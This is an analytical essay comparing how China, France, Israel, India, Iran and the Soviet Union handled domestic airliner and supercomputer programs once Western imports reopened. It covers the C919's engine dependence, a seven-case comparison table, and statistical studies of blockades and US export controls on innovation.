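Many in the Chinese aviation industry think dropping the Y-10 was an error. Science and Technology Daily reports a common view that the history of Chinese airliners would have been different if the state had continued the program, and that later successes rested partly on the Y-10's technical advances. It also reports that an American vice president at Douglas said the Chinese had caught up fifteen years at once. His praise is weak evidence, because McDonnell Douglas hoped to do business in China.

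Wu makes a better case, based on the difference between learning to design a product and learning to build one. After the Y-10 stopped, factories kept up their manufacturing skills by building McDonnell Douglas jets and making parts for Boeing and Airbus, whose engineers closely guarded the core technology, but design experience did not grow. Xinmin Weekly adds that some of the people who had built a large jet ended up making refrigerators, electric fans and minibuses. Wu and others also blame an attitude summed up in a Chinese saying that building is worse than buying, and buying is worse than leasing.

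Zhang Baoxin, a critic of the Y-10, argues that Chinese civil aviation was so backward in the 1970s that it had almost no demand for large airliners, and that the aviation authority played no part in managing or certifying the aircraft. By the time demand grew, the project had already stopped. Science and Technology Daily held that there were good reasons both for starting the Y-10 and for stopping it. Some veterans of the project concede that it lost money as a commercial investment, but they value it as proof that China could design and build a large jet.

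Separating the aircraft from its design team resolves much of the disagreement over the Y-10. The critics are right that China should not have built a fleet of them, because a four-engined jet modelled on a 1950s design would have cost airlines too much in fuel and maintenance compared with the twin-engined jets they could import. But keeping the design team together to develop a better aircraft would have cost far less, and the regret over not doing so seems justified. The option was available at the time. In August 1986 several aviation experts petitioned the government to start on a new 150-seat jet, but that December the State Council chose to produce one with a foreign company instead.

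Nobody can show that the Y-10 team would have succeeded. China launched the program for its next jet, the ARJ21 regional airliner, in 2002, but the plane didn't enter service until 2016, well behind schedule. The delay may have resulted from losing the Y-10's designers, or it may suggest that they would have progressed slowly too.

### A Chinese airframe with foreign engines

In 2007 the government approved a new large airliner, the C919, and a year later it set up the state-owned manufacturer COMAC to build it. Zhang Yanzhong, an adviser to the program, told CGTN that China had learned from the previous fifty years that core technology could not be bought, but also that an aircraft built in isolation would struggle to be certified as airworthy. COMAC therefore took charge of the overall design and final assembly, as Boeing and Airbus do, and ordered many of the main parts from specialist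 suppliers.

*大飞机自主产业链工程* (张 and 赵, 2026), a study of the supply chain by Zhang Yanzhong and Zhao Yong, attributes roughly 37% of an airliner's value to the airframe, 25% to the engines and 38% to onboard systems such as flight controls and electrical power. Chinese state-owned factories make more than 90% of the C919's airframe. Its engine is the LEAP-1C from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Western companies also lead on most of the onboard systems, often through joint ventures in China.

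The C919 was exposed to American export controls because they cover its LEAP-1C engine and the engine's key components. In 2020 the engine supply nearly stopped before Washington granted a temporary licence. By late 2021 COMAC had completed only 34 of 276 planned certification tests, and Bitzinger attributed much of the delay to tighter American controls on parts. The C919 nonetheless received its Chinese type certificate in September 2022, and COMAC delivered the first aircraft that December.

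A more abrupt stop came at the end of May 2025, when the Trump administration suspended export licences for the LEAP-1C engine and other COMAC equipment. According to the German trade report *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac*, the administration restored them in early July, after the two governments reached an agreement in London on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and many other industrial products. China got its engines back because it dominates the supply of these metals and could withhold them. Its domestic engine was still years from service and can have had little to do with the decision.

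China resumed buying foreign parts for the C919 after the suspension. All the C919s in commercial service use the LEAP-1C, and COMAC delivered 11 of them in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Some of those could have used engines that arrived before the suspension. Stronger evidence comes from the US Commerce Department, which in October 2026 was limiting the number of parts it licensed for COMAC to keep the company from stockpiling. It is unclear whether the limit covers engines.

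A stockpile of spare parts is also insurance, and often cheaper than a factory. It protects the buyer only until it runs out, but the 2025 suspension lasted about five weeks. The supplier has as much reason to prevent stockpiling as the buyer has to do it. American officials saw aircraft parts as leverage for future concessions and were reluctant to guarantee supply, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*. China had also agreed in 2026 to buy 200 Boeing jets and wanted several years' worth of spares for them, but again got no promise. This is the kind of dependence Hirschman described, and on the insurance model the lack of a guarantee makes a domestic engine worth more.

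### Deliveries and the CJ-1000A at the end of 2026

COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, 42 of them to China's three big state airlines. Bitzinger suspected in 2021 that Beijing had pushed the airlines into their orders, and it may well have. But the airlines are using the aircraft. Each C919 made an average of 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of the year, compared with 3.7 for the Airbus A320.

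Output is the larger problem. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reports that COMAC's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026 and links this to access to Western engines and avionics (the aircraft's electronics). It also mentions that COMAC's programs are still maturing, so export controls are probably not the whole cause. Eleven C919s in nine months is about 15 a year. Zhang and Zhao expect China to add more than 4,000 airliners over the next ten years, and at this rate the C919 would supply less than 4% of them.

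Imports will fill most of the gap. Comoglio (2026), in *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets*, reported in November that China Eastern, the C919's first customer, had chosen CFM engines for 101 new Airbus A320neo family jets. The airline has 17 C919s. China both imports complete airliners and builds its own, but the domestic program is small.

Beijing may also be using its import orders to help the C919 win approval abroad. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) relays a claim that Airbus deliveries to China were late because Europe was slow to approve the Chinese jet. Chen's *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (July 2026) reported that European test flights were nearly over but that nobody could say when certification would come.

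China's state engine maker, AECC, is developing the CJ-1000A to replace the LEAP-1C. The engine has passed most of the tests it needs for Chinese certification, which insiders expect in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), a Guancha article that draws on the South China Morning Post. Many of those tests took place on ground rigs or in chambers that simulate high altitude. After certification, the engine must still be flown on a C919 and approved for use on it, so passengers are unlikely to fly with it much before the end of the decade. It is meant to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but its actual fuel use and reliability will become clear only in airline service.

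The cutoffs only partly explain the CJ-1000A. In 2015 Science and Technology Daily was already reporting a general expectation that China would have its own advanced engine for large airliners in 10 to 15 years, and that now looks about right. The interruptions of 2020 and 2025 strengthened the case for the engine. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, said its purpose was to secure supply and give airlines a choice, without replacing imported engines altogether.

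Others want to go further, and Zhang Yanzhong seems to have moved that way. When the C919 got its certificate, Zhang defended the use of foreign suppliers, saying experience supported it. In 2026 Zhang and Zhao wrote that this model no longer met China's need for security, and called for a supply chain that China controls. One drawback is that a C919 without Western engines and systems would be harder to sell abroad, because foreign airlines know that equipment and can get it maintained.

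### Splitting an airliner and splitting a chip

China could build its own airframe and import the engine because the two are fairly separate products. An engine has few enough connections to the rest of the aircraft that two companies can agree on them in advance. Specialist firms sell engines to several aircraft makers, and regulators certify engines separately from aircraft. Buyers of the A320neo, for example, can choose between engines from two manufacturers.

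The separation has limits. A new engine type on a certified aircraft counts as a major design change, so COMAC will have to recheck the structural loads, the airflow over the wing and the links to the flight controls. The onboard systems are harder to separate, because flight controls depend on hydraulics and electrical power, which both depend on the engines. This partly explains why these systems remain one of the weak points in China's supply chain, although none is as well known as the engine.

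Chip production is also divided among companies. Nvidia designs the H200, TSMC makes the processor, and other firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. In principle, a Chinese designer could import the memory or the finished processor and do the rest at home, much as COMAC imports engines and C-DAC imported processors for PARAM. American controls target this route by restricting the memory on its own while letting approved customers buy a finished H200. An airline can replace a worn LEAP engine, but nobody can reuse an H200's memory in a Huawei chip, because the manufacturer has bonded it into one package with the processor.

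COMAC needs two imported LEAP engines to finish each C919, so importing them raises Chinese output, and a cutoff would stop the production line. A finished accelerator such as the H200 competes with a domestic one for the same place in a data center, as an imported Airbus competes with a C919. Only imported memory or processors would raise Huawei's output the way LEAP engines raise COMAC's. Engine imports are therefore a poor guide to how H200 sales will affect Chinese chipmakers, and Airbus imports are a better one.

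Airlines also split work between imported and domestic aircraft, much as a chip buyer can use one kind of chip for training and the other for inference. They fly C919s and A320s on different routes, and need separate pilot training and stocks of spares for each. Similarly, a company with two kinds of accelerator has to maintain its software for both.

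## Four shorter cases and a comparison of all seven

The Soviet Union, India and China each had a sizable program under way, or at least approved, when Western suppliers offered mainframes, supercomputers and airliners again. Israel and Iran, by contrast, had almost nothing of their own when American controls loosened for them. France's program was building a different kind of computer from the one Washington had refused. China's supercomputer builders had working machines that were far slower than the American ones they could soon import.

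### France and the Control Data 6600

In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* committed the United States to opposing new nuclear forces outside NATO's control, which in practice meant France's. Officials were less sure whether the policy covered computers. Dean Rusk wrote in a *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant* that the main issue with two pending sales was whether blocking them would slow France's nuclear program enough to justify interfering with trade.

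Washington blocked the sale of the CDC 6600, a Control Data supercomputer, to France's Atomic Energy Commission. Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, dates the refusal to May 1965, though another French account puts it a year later. In July 1966 the French government launched Plan Calcul, a program to create a French computer industry. General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, France's main computer maker, probably did as much to prompt the plan as the refusal, which people often give as the reason. The plan was poorly suited to replacing the blocked supercomputer, since its new company, CII, was to make medium-sized machines for business, and its very large computer, the P4, remained a vague idea.

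In October 1966 the French and American governments compromised. The civilian side of France's atomic energy commission could buy American supercomputers and had a CDC 6600 a year later, but the ban on sales to its weapons division stayed. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

The weapons ban began to weaken in the mid-1970s. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt write in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had told the French that a request for a newer CDC 7600 would get sympathetic consideration. France ordered the machine before it had a licence. IBM then complained, because officials had told it to drop a similar sale. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger recommended an exception in 1976, partly because the French weapons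 program was so advanced that a refusal would slow it only somewhat. The published memorandum does not record Ford's decision.

CII merged that year with Honeywell-Bull, the French subsidiary of an American company. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the program's archives, concludes that the government wanted an ordinary industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

### Israel and the Technion's Cray

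The Technion, Israel's leading engineering university, began trying to buy a Cray X-MP in 1988. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, the United States denied Cray a licence in 1989 because the Technion did research on nuclear-capable missiles. The JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel*, from about 1990, describes an application still held up although the Technion had agreed to unannounced American inspections. The Weizmann Institute was considering cancelling its order for a smaller IBM machine, which it expected to be obsolete within two years.

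The refusals covered little else. Between 1988 and 1992 the United States approved 238 computer licences for Israeli users linked to the country's uninspected nuclear program, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli Buyers Get Nuclear-related Goods from the United States*. Israel also made little effort to build a supercomputer. The Hebrew University's *The Makbilan Project* describes a parallel computer that researchers assembled from Intel boards between 1989 and 1995, mainly to study programming. In 1992 the Technion bought two computers from another supplier, the British company Meiko, according to Dor On's *American supercomuters used by Israel to advance its nuclear program*.

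In November 1994 Washington approved the sale of nine machines to Israeli universities. The Commerce and State departments supported the largest sale and the Pentagon opposed it, so the National Security Council made the final decision. Israel promised to use the machines only for civilian work, and Times Higher Education reported that they would run jobs 50 to 100 times faster than the researchers' workstations. A year later a looser American threshold removed the need for a security plan for many computers. Cray could then supply a secret Defense Ministry site that government experts had turned down in October 1995, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

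Israel did not maintain even its imported supercomputers. The universities' supercomputer unit last upgraded its equipment in 2002 and closed about 12 years after it opened because it lacked a modest budget, according to Hayadan's *The National Supercomputer Unit will be closed*. Pinchas Bar Yosef, who chaired the unit's steering committee, said that the treasury and the universities had been interested in supercomputers only while Israel could not import them.

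### China's supercomputers

China built supercomputers before it could buy American ones. In 1983 the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, finished the first Galaxy, which could do 100 million calculations a second. China's weather center ordered a Galaxy-II in 1988 and had it running in October 1993. By then the machine was badly out of date. The CIA's *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research* (1994) judged it comparable to Western workstations that cost under $100,000. Its processors had a slower clock speed than a 1970s Cray. CIA analysts thought it adequate for forecasting but were almost certain that Chinese meteorologists would prefer a Cray, partly because most weather centers abroad used Crays and could share programs.

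Five days before leaving office in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of a Cray to China for weather forecasting. Time reported that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had objected strongly. The Clinton administration then loosened the general limits in 1994 and 1996. After the 1996 change, a Chinese buyer that did not identify itself as a military, missile or nuclear site could import computers of up to 7 billion operations a second without a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Dual-Use American Equipment Licensed for Export to China 1988–1998* (2017) counts 286 high-performance computers that entered China from January 1996 to November 1998. China had let American officials verify the locations of at most three of them. According to the House Select Committee's *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, a report from the late 1990s, China allowed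 no checks after a computer's first six months in the country.

The Chinese programs continued. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Dawning 1* (2024), one of the academy's centers began work on the Dawning line in 1990 and finished the first machine in 1993, and its successors became a commercial brand, Sugon. A Dawning computer was the tenth fastest in the world in June 2004. By November 2010 the Changsha university's Tianhe-1A was the fastest, according to doc.surf's *Supercomputing in China*.

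When the US Commerce Department blocked sales to the university, it noted that the Tianhe machines ran on American processors. Samuel's *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers* quotes the department's notice, which links the machines to nuclear weapons work. The university had planned to double the size of Tianhe-2 in 2015 with more Intel chips, but The Register (2015) reported that the US government had refused Intel a licence.

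In June 2016, fourteen months after the refusal, a different Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest, using processors designed in China. That was too little time to design a processor and build such a machine, and an earlier Sunway had already run on Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal therefore did not create the Sunway line, though it probably helped its budget. The effect was clearer on Tianhe-2, where engineers had replaced the missing Intel accelerators with a Chinese model by 2018.

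### Iran's airliner orders

Iran's airlines were flying very old aircraft when the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016. American rules covered European airliners too, because they contain American parts. In September 2016 the US Treasury licensed 17 Airbus aircraft and 80 Boeings for Iran Air, according to Bird & Bird's *Iran Sanctions*. Washington could amend or revoke the licences, which required the airline to use the aircraft only for commercial flights.

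Iran Air ordered about 100 aircraft from Airbus, 80 from Boeing and 20 from ATR, a Franco-Italian maker of turboprops. The Boeing agreement was worth $16.6 billion at list prices but never became a firm order. Eghtesad Online's *ATR Applies to US for New Iran License* links this to doubts about whether the Trump administration would let the licence stand. In May 2018 the administration withdrew from the nuclear agreement and gave suppliers 90 days to stop. ATR delivered its last five aircraft to Tehran on August 5, a day before the first sanctions returned, according to bne IntelliNews' *Five new ATR jets delivered to Iran from France ahead of* (2018). Iran Air's chief executive said the airline had received 16 aircraft in total, according to Tasnim's *Iran Air Chief*, or about 8% of its orders. The sanctions also barred the makers from supplying parts or support for aircraft they had already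 delivered, according to AIN's *ATR Seeks New Export License for Iran Deliveries* (2018).

Iran had no substitute for these jets. The closest it had was the IrAn-140, a 52-seat Ukrainian turboprop that it assembled from kits. One crashed after take-off from Tehran in 2014, killing 39 people.

### The seven cases side by side

The table below dates each case from when the supplier government first allowed substantial sales, and gives outcomes two and ten years later. The quality gap is the one users faced at the starting date. The perceived risk of a new cutoff is based on evidence of what people thought at the time, because hindsight makes events such as Iran's loss of its aircraft look predictable.

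| Case and reopening | Quality gap | Conditions | Perceived risk of a new cutoff | Who decided | Domestic program | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French supercomputers, 1966 | No French machine of that class | Civilian use only | Unknown in 1966, low by 1975 | Atomic agency for imports, government for Plan Calcul | One state-backed company with state customers | Dual track | Return (disputable) |
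| Soviet mainframes, 1969 | Wide; Ryad not yet in production | Licences, capacity limits, usage reports | Unknown | Ministries | About 70 plants with state customers | Dual track, few imports | Dual track, few imports |
| Chinese airliners, 1971 | Wide; Y-10 not yet flying | Few known | Unknown | Government, with the state airline as customer | Over 300 organizations, no willing customer | Dual track | Dual track (return a year later) |
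| Indian supercomputers, 1994 | Wide on real programs | Licences and limits on speed | Mixed | Users for the fastest machines, government for PARAM | About 200 engineers with state customers | Dual track | Dual track |
| Chinese supercomputers, 1994 | Very wide | Promises of civilian use, few checks | Unknown | Users for imports, government for Galaxy and Dawning | Two state lines with state customers | Dual track | Dual track |
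| Israeli supercomputers, 1994 | No substitute | Promise of civilian use, access for Cray staff | Probably low | Universities, with government money | A research project | Return | Return |
| Iranian airliners, 2016 | No substitute for large jets | Commercial use, revocable licences | High | State airline and government | Kit assembly of a small turboprop | Return under way | Imports lost in 2018 |

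The Indian row starts in 1994 because American machines became fairly easy to buy that year. Starting it with the first Cray contract in 1988 would not change either outcome.

### Conditions that go with each outcome

None of the seven cases counts as persistence. The Soviet Union came closest because it imported so few Western computers, and a stricter coder could fairly classify it as persistence. But it would have bought more if it had not been short of foreign currency and export licences, so it is a poor example of a state that refused imports.

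Israel and Iran returned to imports at once because they had almost nothing to give up, so "returned" slightly overstates the choice they made. Their cases show that a state without a substitute buys what it can get, but not whether a government will close a working factory. Only China's Y-10 provides evidence on that question from a real aircraft, and the government let it lapse after its obvious customer had refused it.

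Programs with state customers lasted longer. India's government placed PARAMs in universities, China's military and weather service took Galaxies, and Soviet planners assigned Ryads to ministries and factories. The domestic machines did not have to compete with a Cray for these orders, so imports could not take away all of a program's customers.

In most of the dual-track cases, the imports and the domestic machines went to different users. Indian forecasters had a Cray while universities had PARAMs, and Aeroflot had American computers while Soviet factories ran on Ryad. French atomic scientists bought from Control Data and IBM, while CII sold smaller machines to French ministries. When users divide this way, imports displace little domestic output, because their buyers would not have chosen a domestic machine or could not have done their work on one.

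Supplier governments helped to draw these lines. When they allow exports only for civilian use, a country's weapons laboratories cannot import computers and become customers for domestic ones. China's nuclear weapons designers were due to receive their own Galaxy-II in 1994, and India's nuclear laboratory built Anupam. France is the exception, because nobody there was building a supercomputer that the weapons division could use. Kissinger expected the French to respond to a refusal by combining several weaker American computers they already had.

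The quality gap between domestic and imported computers was wide in all seven cases, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of 1998 testimony by Congress's audit agency, described Chinese and Indian high-performance computers as still limited in capability four years after the reopening, yet both governments kept paying for them.

If states keep substitutes as insurance, perceived risk should matter most, but the evidence on it is the thinnest, and three of the seven entries are unknown. Iran's is the best documented. Iran relied entirely on imports when the chance of another cutoff was plainly high, which contradicts the insurance model's simplest prediction. The model can still explain this choice if a domestic large jet would have cost Iran far more than any cutoff. That is likely, since China, with a much larger aviation industry, needed sixteen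 years after the C919's launch to put it into service. Iran's orders also show that the model should consider the seller's fears as well as the buyer's. Boeing was as worried about the licence as Iran had reason to be, and Iran could not have completed its return to imports without a firm order from Boeing.

### Three buyers under one set of American rules

India, China and Israel can be compared more closely because all three gained access to American supercomputers at about the same time, as the Clinton administration loosened its controls. The 1996 rules put them in the same group, with Russia and 46 other countries, and set a lower speed limit for military buyers than for civilian ones, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). India and China kept their own programs, and Israel never started one.

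The obvious difference is that in 1994 India and China already had teams, budgets and state customers, while Israel had a research project at one university. On this reading, programs survived largely because they already existed when imports reopened.

Israel also differed in other ways. It was a close American partner, and the American refusals had been narrow, so its officials had less reason to fear a wider cutoff. It was also a much smaller country, with fewer users for domestically made machines. Any of these differences could explain why it never built a substitute and why it didn't miss one later. The comparison includes only one case of return, so we can't separate their effects. Bar Yosef's remark fits another explanation, that officials wanted a supercomputer mainly because Washington had refused it. If that motive is common, interest in domestic programs should also fade after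 a reopening. It did fade in Israel, but budgets in India and China suggest that it didn't fade there.

### France as the worst fit

France fits the pattern least well. Plan Calcul had the state money and state customers that kept programs alive elsewhere, but its company, CII, still lost its independence within ten years of the compromise over the CDC 6600. French users had good access to American computers throughout, and the government had to buy from CII because the company could not find enough other customers.

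The French case may not belong with the rest. The refused product was a supercomputer and CII made business machines, so Plan Calcul was hardly a substitute. If only a French supercomputer counts, France had none and belongs with Israel as a simple return to imports starting in 1967. If Plan Calcul counts, its end is hard to date. The company created by the 1976 merger was majority French-owned, continued to make computers in France and still received state aid, which could be seen as the plan surviving under another name. The table lists the case as a "return" because an American partner's designs and capital replaced much of what the plan had set out to make French.

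### Limits of the comparison

People remember these seven cases because a refusal became a diplomatic quarrel or because engineers built a machine that a museum or ministry still celebrates. A state that quietly dropped a half-finished project when imports resumed would leave little trace. The Makbilan computer is easy to find only because its university kept a web page about it. The sample therefore probably contains too many projects that survived, and the dual track may be less common than five in seven.

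The cases are also not fully independent. The same American policy changes opened sales to India, China and Israel, so the seven cases include only five separate reopenings. American export policy shaped the sales in all five.

Outcomes depend heavily on when one measures them. China's airliners count as a dual track in 1981, a return in 1999 and a dual track again today, and all three codings are accurate. Two years is too short for most governments to close a program, so the two-year column contains little except dual tracks and states that had no program.

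The most serious gap is that no case combines a complete reopening with a substitute that is nearly as good as the import. The airliner sales of the 1970s were perhaps the most open, but the Chinese design had not yet flown. CoCom's easing of 1990 was also broad, but Ryad was years behind and about to lose its purpose. In 2016 China had a supercomputer equal to any in the world, but the United States was tightening its controls. In theory, persistence becomes more attractive as the substitute improves, but that cannot be tested with these cases. Persistence may be absent from the table because states dislike it, or only because none of them has yet had a good enough substitute when imports were offered.

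### How one recoded case changes the pattern

Of the conditions in the table, having state customers best separates the programs that were still running after ten years from those that were not. The French, the Soviet, the Indian and the Chinese supercomputers had state customers, and three of these four programs were still running after ten years. Of the three programs without state customers, Israel, Iran and the Y-10, only the Y-10 was still running.

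If state customers made no difference and the four surviving programs were scattered at random among the seven cases, there would be 35 equally likely arrangements. In 12 of them, exactly three survivors fall among the four programs with state customers, and in one, all four do. A split at least as favorable to the theory as the actual one would therefore occur by chance 37% of the time (13 of 35), so the actual split is weak evidence for the theory. The next table repeats the calculation after changing one or two entries that a reasonable historian could code differently.

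| Coding | Survivors with state customers | Survivors without | Chance of so strong a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 37% |
| France counted as a survivor | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 14% |
| Chinese airliners measured one year later | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 11% |
| Both of these changes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 3% |
| Soviet case dated from 1990, others as in the first table | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 63% |

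How important state customers seem depends on how the cases are classified and dated, even when the facts stay the same. State customers would seem almost decisive if the merged French company counted as a survivor and the Y-10 were assessed a year later. Dating the Soviet case from CoCom's easing in 1990, after which users abandoned Ryad within ten years, would make state customers seem irrelevant.

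Even the 3% is too generous, because it treats state customers as a condition chosen in advance, when they stand out here because they fit better than the other columns. If five unrelated conditions each had an 11% chance of producing a clean-looking split, at least one would do so about 45% of the time. The 45% is only a rough guide because the real columns are related, since large programs tend to have state customers. The argument for state customers rests more on the mechanism, seen in the Y-10's failure to find a buyer and PARAM's survival on government orders.

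## Statistical studies of industries after protection or embargo

Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of state customers from everything else that differed between France, India and Iran. Statistical studies get more evidence by comparing dozens of regions or thousands of firms within a country, some of them affected more than others by a blockade or export control. The regions and firms that were barely affected indicate what would have happened to the others without the restriction.

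These studies usually use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that firms under an export control went from 10 patents a year to 16, while similar firms outside it went from 10 to 13. The estimated effect of the control is 3 patents, the difference between the two increases. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. A historian asking why India built the PARAM supercomputer has no such comparison group.

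### The Napoleonic blockade

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) is the study closest to this choice. It follows French cotton spinning through the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–1815 and for most of a century afterward.

Around 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, and Britain had about 18,000. Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French entrepreneurs still obtained blueprints and some British engineers, but French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. Then the wars disrupted trade, and in late 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent to British goods. British merchants were eager to sell, but for French spinners the closure had the same effect as a British refusal to sell, because it removed their foreign competitor.

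Smugglers got British goods through the blockade mostly in the south. Napoleon's troops held much of the North Sea coast, so goods for northern France had to take long detours. The British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and smugglers worked from Gibraltar and Malta, and through Spain after it rose against French rule in 1808. In the 2015 working-paper version, Juhász used ship movements from a London shipping newspaper to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department, or administrative district. She counted a kilometer by sea as 0.15 of a kilometer by land and found that the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometers, with the largest increases in the northwest.

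Juhász's sample covers the spinning capacity of 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. Between those years the number of mechanized spindles in the French Empire nearly quadrupled, from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The two largest spinning departments were near Lyon in 1803 and on the English Channel in 1812. Near the Spanish border, where British yarn was coming in, modern firms went bankrupt. Juhász found that a department at the 75th percentile of distance increases gained more spindles per head than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average department's spindles per head in 1812.

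The war could have favored northern industry for some other reason, so Juhász ran the same test on wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, and found no such shift. The state did not drive the growth of French cotton spinning, which lacked the state customers that seemed important in the seven cases. The army wore wool, and Napoleon disliked cotton because France had to import it raw. He put high tariffs on raw cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

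After 1815 trade routes returned to normal, and the north kept its lead. Each extra spindle that a department owed to the blockade in 1812 was associated with 2 or 3 extra spindles in 1840 and 5 or 6 in 1887. French spinning as a whole grew about threefold and fivefold over the same periods, so the protected departments roughly kept their share of a growing industry. Spinning shrank in many southern departments. Firms in the departments with more spindles also produced more per worker in 1840. Industrial income per head was higher there in 1860, but the difference had faded by 1896.

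These long-run estimates use only the part of each department's 1812 capacity that the rise in distance predicts, which excludes natural advantages such as a good location. That prediction is fairly weak by the usual statistical test, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### What reopened in 1815, and what did not

The main weakness for the present question is that trade with Britain never fully reopened. France kept banning British cotton cloth until a treaty of 1860 and then charged tariffs of 20–30%, according to *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016), an essay by the pseudonymous economic historian Pseudoerasmus. In 1815 the north lost only the extra protection it had enjoyed over the south. The study therefore shows that a lead built under strong protection can survive a cut to ordinary protection, but not that the industry could have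 survived free trade.

The evidence on whether the French cotton industry became competitive is mixed. France went from a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and cotton made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828, so some firms could compete abroad. But Pseudoerasmus cites estimates that French spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than British goods, even though French wages were over a third lower. Many of the "mechanized" spindles in Juhász's study were on machines that workers turned by hand. Juhász replied that France would hardly have moved into factory production so early without the protection. Both points can be true, since the industry was large and lasting but still well behind Britain's after half a century of protection.

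The treaty of 1860 comes closer to a real reopening, and the industry did not collapse. In eastern France, the share of spinning machines that were automatic rose from 9% in 1856 to 80% in 1868, while the number of spindles rose from 320,000 to 464,000. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there is no comparison group and tariffs still gave the mills some protection. Pseudoerasmus proposed the treaty as a natural experiment in its own right.

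### What American suppliers and their Chinese customers did

Most studies of modern controls use the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations that American firms may supply only under a licence, which officials usually refuse. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched Chinese organizations on this list and two smaller lists to their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with similarly sized American exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

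The suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list 50–75% more often than the comparison firms did, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. They did not make up the loss elsewhere. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% within 20 trading days of a listing, or about $130 billion in total for the 156 suppliers in the stock-market sample. Revenue later fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. The US Census Bureau's *CTRL+EXP+DEL* found a similar spillover after the 2014 controls on Russia, when affected American firms also exported less of other products and to other countries. A new licence policy may therefore not be enough to bring back suppliers that have abandoned customers they could legally serve.

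The listed Chinese firms replaced their suppliers more easily. Their total number of suppliers barely changed, because they added new Chinese ones as American ones left. Their existing suppliers in other foreign countries also earned more revenue.

The data's main weakness is that they record whether two firms do business, but not how much they trade or how well the products work. A company that swaps an American chip for a much worse Chinese one therefore appears to have fully replaced its supplier. The data also come largely from public disclosures, and a firm under sanctions has reason to keep its suppliers secret.

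*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) combined American product controls on semiconductors with monthly trade data. American chip exports to China fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. China was thus partly replacing imported chips with imported machines for making them, so its domestic chip production still depended on foreign suppliers. Trade data do not show how many working chips those machines produced.

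CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have turned to domestic chips since 2022, most visibly in older and simpler types. It has no comparison group. China's capacity in those types had been growing much faster than world demand since 2014, so some of the shift would probably have happened without the export controls.

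### Did the denied firms innovate more?

The strongest evidence that they did comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. The US government proposed controls on 77 product categories but dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, up to 2013. The table gives the changes for the first group relative to the second.

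| Outcome for importers of controlled products | Change |
|---|---|
| Imports of these products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of these products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Other countries' suppliers made up only part of the loss, and the firms put far more into research while selling slightly less. Among the Chinese companies that supplied controlled products to these importers, patent applications related to those products rose by 361%, with no clear change in other patents. The rise was from a very small base and amounts to about 0.07 extra applications per supplier per year. The researchers also had to use supplier records from 2014, so a firm that entered the business because of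 the rule would look like a long-standing supplier, which could inflate the estimate.

The dropped products are an imperfect comparison because officials did not choose them at random. They considered military usefulness first, then how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same product. Chinese planners may also have been funding the militarily useful technologies that American officials kept under control, in which case their funding, not the controls, would explain some of the extra research. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

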